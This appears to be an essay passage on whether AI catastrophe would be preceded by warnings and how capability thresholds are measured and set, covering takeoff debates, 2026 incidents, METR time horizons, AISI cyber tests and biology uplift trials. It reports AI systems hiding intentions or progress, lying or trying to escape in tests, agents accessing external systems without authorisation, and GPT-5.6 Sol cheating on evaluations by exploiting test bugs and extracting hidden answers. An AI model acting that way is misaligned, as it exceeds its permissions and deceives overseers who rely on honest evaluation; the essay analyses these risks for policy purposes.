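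If AIs could cause mass destruction before they could hide their intentions, their weaker predecessors would probably give some warning. If AIs learned to hide their intentions first, the warnings might stop before any AI could cause mass destruction, and people might take the lack of warnings as a good sign. Warnings would be especially unlikely if each hostile AI were willing to leave the takeover to a successor.

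### Gradual or sudden progress

Yudkowsky had already argued about continuity with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in late 2021. Christiano expected gradual change. As a test, he predicted that world economic output, which then doubled about every 25 years, would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. He reasoned that if somebody can build an impressive machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and slightly worse versions are still useful. According to Alexander, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

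Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on a graph and still sudden in the ways people care about. If an AI's IQ triples every year, somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. An AI might also conceal its progress. If its IQ is 200 and doubling every six months, and it needs 800 to build a superweapon, it would have to look harmless for only a year.

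Yudkowsky also argued that the underlying progress might not be smooth. Chimpanzees have around four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have around four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear bombs. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it left easy improvements unused. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their products useful and would already have found such improvements. Alexander found this mostly convincing. He thought Yudkowsky needed specific evidence that AI would help a little with AI research, then stop getting more useful for a long stretch, then become superintelligent.

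Christiano's answer makes a large overshoot less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Companies optimise for the abilities customers pay for, which don't include defeating humanity. An AI's ability to do that could jump when an improvement in something else, such as long-term planning, supplied the last skill it required.

The right preparations depend on which picture is correct. If progress is gradual, people will see that something enormous is happening before it becomes deadly. They can test systems slightly below human level, pass laws and correct mistakes, so Alexander suggests working on the ability to steer governments and companies. Keeping the steps between models small and testing each model before building the next would also make sense. Someone who expects gradual progress can tolerate continued development, because people can learn from a mistake at one stage before they reach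 the next.

If progress is sudden, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can test them on the systems that need them, and a law passed only after a disaster will come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers shouldn't advance frontier AI at all. Their conclusion depends on their being right about alignment as well as about warning. A review of their book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

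Gradual progress isn't necessarily safer. A commenter whom Alexander quotes finds it more frightening in some ways, because the strategic situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and because unintelligent systems could kill everyone before a superintelligence existed.

### Recognising a warning

A "warning shot" usually means a failure that alarms people without destroying them. The writer Gwern argues that it will by definition look amateurish, like a small child threatening to kill you. People laugh at the child because they expect it to grow up into a normal adult, which they can't assume about an AI. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes another of his remarks, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people may see a failure as a warning while others see the same failure as a minor bug that a developer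 can easily patch.

Repeated premature alarms may make this worse. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares name a pattern after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that someone easily alarmed raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, everyone has learned to ignore it.

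People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might say the real danger was bad people and ask to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. They cite COVID-19 as a precedent. Many researchers thought a laboratory leak might have caused it, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025.

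*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out conditions a warning must meet to lead to effective action. It has to happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and be a surprise. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would make an impression, but investigators might never learn that AI had been involved, and people might want more AI to help fight the disease.

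Cyberattacks have a different weakness as warnings, since people may get used to them as they become more common. In 2021 a criminal attack led Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to shut its pipeline, which caused shortages and panic buying. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated but, according to the essay, made little lasting impression outside the security world because the power came back within hours. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking operation, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence.

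### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents had accessed external systems without authorisation, and pauses in training followed. These incidents are closer to the classic idea of a warning shot than criminals' use of AI is, because the agents went beyond what their developers had permitted.

The response is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of warnings. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's reaction to earlier signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". Pausing training is a stronger reaction, since a developer that pauses loses time in a race. The public also seemed readier to listen. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when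 so many others didn't?*, noted that people had given much the same warning before. Some people still listened to this one, despite the earlier alarms. Congresswoman Ansari called for a pause two months later.

The incidents also count against the old assumption that AI would go straight from seeming fine to causing a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, had already called that assumption weaker than it used to be, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven. But the incidents are much weaker evidence about whether progress will stay gradual. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected steady growth for a while, and as Alexander put it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Suppose incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by 2026 under the gradual picture, and a 60 percent chance under the sudden one. Somebody who had thought the two pictures equally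 likely should then raise their probability for the gradual one from 50 to 60 percent.

The incidents also don't show how close AI is to being able to cause mass destruction. Entering a computer system without permission might be one step in an attack that could do so, but the hardest step may be another, such as laboratory work. An agent can also exceed its authority without aiming to harm people, so each case needs separate evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

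The disclosures do well on one condition for an effective warning, attribution, because the developers themselves reported that their agents were responsible. Such clear attribution is unusual. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, *Warning shots for AI existential risk* noted that nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. The disclosures do worse on another condition, making a strong impression, because they didn't interrupt most people's daily lives as the fuel shortages of 2021 did.

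How much the pauses help depends on what developers do during them. A company that stops for a month and then trains the model it had planned delays the next step but doesn't make it smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts when Apollo 1 caught fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't yet diagnose failures this way, and mostly retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

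If that is right, a fall in the number of incidents could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that agents had become better at avoiding detection. To tell which, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on catching an agent misbehaving, such as a reliable reading of its intentions from its internal workings.

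## How capability is measured, and why developers and laws set fixed limits

Researchers can measure what a model can do before any incident occurs by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The success rates mostly rise gradually from one model to the next. Yet AI developers' safety policies, and some laws, set fixed limits at which specified safeguards or duties begin. These limits do not by themselves show that developers and lawmakers have found a level of capability that is enough for mass destruction.

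### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of general progress is the 50% time horizon. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works, since it is usually several times faster than the person.

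METR gives each model about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. In a post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) explains the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to this:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

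- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is 50 percent. Setting p to 80 percent and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

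t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and METR's results imply a slope of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then only a tenth of the 50% horizon, or about 70 minutes. With those values, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
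| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

If there were a bar at 12 hours, β would be enormous. The model would complete every shorter task and fail every longer one, so its 50% and 80% horizons would be the same.

But the smooth curve is partly an average over tasks that individually behave much more like thresholds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent success rate can therefore mean that a model reliably does half the tasks and reliably fails the other half. To find out whether a model can do a particular dangerous task, researchers have to test that task or something very close to it.

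### How far the horizon can be trusted

METR's January 2026 table gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 200 times as long. That figure includes METR's March correction of a statistical mistake that had raised the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

That figure is also close to the highest METR can measure with its present tasks. METR put the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. By January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others.

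The 12-hour estimate depends on choices METR could reasonably have made differently. If METR leaves out the tasks it has published, the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls to about seven hours. If METR counts the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon falls to nine hours, even though passing those tasks would make it a better model. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

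OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created a worse problem by cheating. It exploited bugs in the tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In June 2026 METR calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

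METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law had set a limit of 50 hours, lawyers could have disputed whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it.

The horizon also varies between kinds of work. One of its creators, writing for METR in January 2026, says that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He says nobody has measured a 99% horizon because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would look unreliable.

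This gap matters for the argument about catastrophe because a group that can try again after every failure may be content with a model that succeeds half the time, but an AI whose developer would shut it down after one failed attempt needs a success rate closer to 99 percent. The horizon has not been measured at that rate.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a task that looks more like a real attack. It built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that ends with full control of the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's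 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

It is hard to say when AI crossed the bar here, because the answer depends on how often a model has to finish. If once is enough, Mythos Preview crossed it in April. If it has to finish more than half the time, the newer version crossed it in May. If it has to finish nearly every time, neither version did. Opus 4.6 never finished but could get halfway, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to steal some files or who could do the rest himself.

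Danger can jump even when capability grows smoothly, because a small improvement at each step of an attack can greatly increase how often the whole attack succeeds. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 percent of steps to finish the attack 30 percent of the time, and at about 98.4 percent to finish it 60 percent of the time. A gain of about two percentage points at each step would therefore double the number of completed attacks.

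The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by luck nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a different simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real.

AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Whether a model passes a fixed threshold can therefore depend on how much computing it may use. The simulated network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

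AISI also measures time horizons on shorter cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend. AISI cautions that none of this shows when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. To predict that date from the trend, someone would also need to know what task length corresponds to the threshold.

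### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, evaluators usually ask how much an AI would help a person. Tests of knowledge may be a poor guide to this. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that doesn't show that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

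The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). Because so few succeeded, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI, or making success 2.6 times as likely.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks, which they had not originally planned to do. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped somewhat, but participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

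Writing for METR in February 2026, a researcher there who helped run the trial says that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do, because they also measure participants' skill at using it. For example, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running.

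A reanalysis makes the trial look less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined one stage that began with choices a person could make entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 ended up using choices that could have worked. Twelve people completed the stage, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29. The practical work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, and bad advice may have been a bigger one.

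The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41 percent overstates the average beginner's ability. But Rodriguez and colleagues found several mistakes that the models of 2026 no longer make, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift, which would mean the level this trial measured was already changing.

Most newer trials have been computer-based. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the idea that the hardest step determines how difficult a plan is.

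The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial published in November 2026. The trial compared how well Beam and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and it involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, citing the small sample and one extreme result. This conclusion is too strong because both are reasons to be unsure. Reflection says it is also running laboratory trials for more capable models.

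### Where developers have drawn their lines

OpenAI sets its limits in its Preparedness Framework. The second version, from April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

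OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat, and as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

As a precaution, OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to the system card published with the model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical for self-improvement. METR had no reliable time horizon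 for the model, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI shared.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two limits for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert help, and damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

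For CB-1 risks, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and stronger security against model theft. It has used such protections since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model needed them. CB-2 risks call for stronger protection. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but the line between them is clearly a matter of judgement.

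Google DeepMind calls its limits critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". When a model reaches a level, the company tightens security and must review whether safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly.

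Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not reached any critical level.

### Compute limits in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone with the right records can calculate that total. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

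Many models are over the limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the limit. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

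Training compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^25 operations in two years with an eighth of the compute, well below the limit. The count also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which made a large difference in AISI's simulated attack.

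### Does a limit say how much is enough?

Compute limits serve to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to mark a level of intelligence that is enough for mass destruction. The EU AI Act ties systemic risk to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission can change the Act's limit of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. GPT-4-scale models have been over that limit for years, and hardly anyone thinks that GPT-4 could kill millions of people.

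The developers' limits come closer to such a claim because they mention catastrophic damage, and CB-2 comes closest. But Anthropic defines CB-2 by what a model could help people do, and doesn't name a level of general intelligence that would be enough to do it. The definition works much like that of "extremely powerful" systems in *AI Survival Stories*. A model above CB-2 is dangerous in the wrong hands almost by definition, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a given model is above it.

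Even then, "significantly help" is a weaker standard than "enough". These limits are about uplift, which is how much a model improves a team's chance of success, and that chance can still be low after a large uplift. For example, if a model raised the chance from 1 percent to 3 percent, that might well count as significant help, yet the team would still fail 97 times in 100.

Developers sometimes place a model above a limit without claiming that the model has reached it. OpenAI first designated models as High, and Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections, because they were uncertain whether the models had reached the limits. Neither critics nor proponents of the catastrophe argument can fairly cite these decisions as proof that the developers think these models could cause mass destruction.

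The limits are better understood as points that someone chose on a continuum in order to act. On the invented risk curve from earlier, the precaution worth taking above a risk of 0.2 percent becomes worthwhile at a capability of about 74. A stricter precaution that costs five times as much for the same reduction in risk becomes worthwhile above 1 percent, at about 87. A developer could sensibly write both numbers into its policy, even though nothing special happens to the AI at either point and the best guess for the real bar in that example is 100.

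### The case for bright lines

A developer that decided how careful to be separately for each model would decide under pressure, because it would have just spent a great deal of money on training and a rival would be about to release something similar. If it had published a limit two years earlier, its staff, its customers and the government could hold it to that limit.

Limits also help developers time their safeguards. The METR researcher who worked on the biology trial distinguishes when to start building safeguards from when they have to work reliably. Safeguards against misuse in biology probably took months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show that its model is dangerous will be late. The trial took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between, which he thinks is tolerable if a company can still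 tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded.

For the same reason, it makes sense to set the limit well below the point where the danger becomes unacceptable, so a limit that looks too cautious may just be allowing for measurement error. If a test score could be off by 10 points on the invented scale, safeguards needed at 74 should be ready by 64.

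### Arbitrary, and easy to move

A fixed limit can be useful even if, as critics complain, the exact number is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why systemic risk should begin at 10^25 FLOP rather than 2 × 10^25, but the same is true of most useful legal limits. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit for alcohol in a driver's blood from 80 to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres, while England kept 80. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at either number, but both countries were better off with a limit than they would have been if police officers had to estimate each driver's chance of a crash.

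Police can measure a driver's blood alcohol precisely, and researchers have data on a great many crashes. A developer has no comparable measurement or data when it decides whether its model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help, and it has a large financial interest in the answer.

Outside testing helps only partly. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

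A more damaging complaint is that developers move the limits as they approach them. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in February 2026 in the third version of its policy. Under that version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

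A better estimate of the danger is a good reason to change a limit. If a careful trial showed that a limit was far too low, for example, keeping it would waste money and deny people useful tools. Pressure from competitors is a poor reason, because the limit was supposed to hold under that pressure. Anthropic can reply that the world gains little if the most careful company stops and the others carry on. That may be true, but since a voluntary limit apparently holds only until it becomes expensive, it is an argument for making the limits binding on everyone.

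OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence on the other side, because the company applied its highest cybersecurity level to its flagship model and restricted full access when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear. It still released the model to the public with those cybersecurity abilities blocked, so crossing the limit changed the safeguards more than it delayed the product.

### Limits on risk

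Another proposal is to limit the risk itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. American and European aviation regulators have long used this approach, and expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

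A risk limit applies directly to what people care about, and it adjusts when the world changes. Suppose every company that sells synthetic DNA began to screen its orders. A model that gives good advice on biology would then be less dangerous, although its test scores would be the same, and a fixed capability limit would now be stricter than necessary. If companies instead gave their AI agents control of more laboratories and power grids, the same limit would be too lax.

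The risk is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and study decades of accidents. Much of the work on AI risk limits lacks comparable evidence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities of extinction applies to it too.

Forecasts can roughly link capability to risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the biology trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This forecast treats risk as a matter of degree, with no threshold.

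Suppose, for illustration, that the same relationship holds for smaller uplifts, so that the likelihood of an outbreak grows as a fixed power of the uplift. That power would be about 0.43, since 5^0.43 is about 2. The trial's best estimate, a 1.4-fold uplift, would then mean a rise in likelihood of about 16 percent, but the ends of its interval, 0.74 and 2.62, would mean a 12 percent fall and a 51 percent rise. If a regulator banned any model that raised the likelihood by more than 50 percent, the largest trial of its kind would not have been enough to determine whether the models of mid-2025 were legal, because the top of its interval is just above that limit.

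Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is hard to estimate reliably. They recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability limits, and then rely mostly on those limits from day to day. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears that risk.

Google DeepMind's reference to "additional expected harm" partly ties its capability limits to risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does so too. Developers who sign it must define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. But outsiders can't learn from either document what probability of how many deaths a developer has decided to accept. Until developers or governments publish such a figure, critics can't check whether a capability limit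 is in the right place, and a developer can change a limit without having to show that the risk stays the same.
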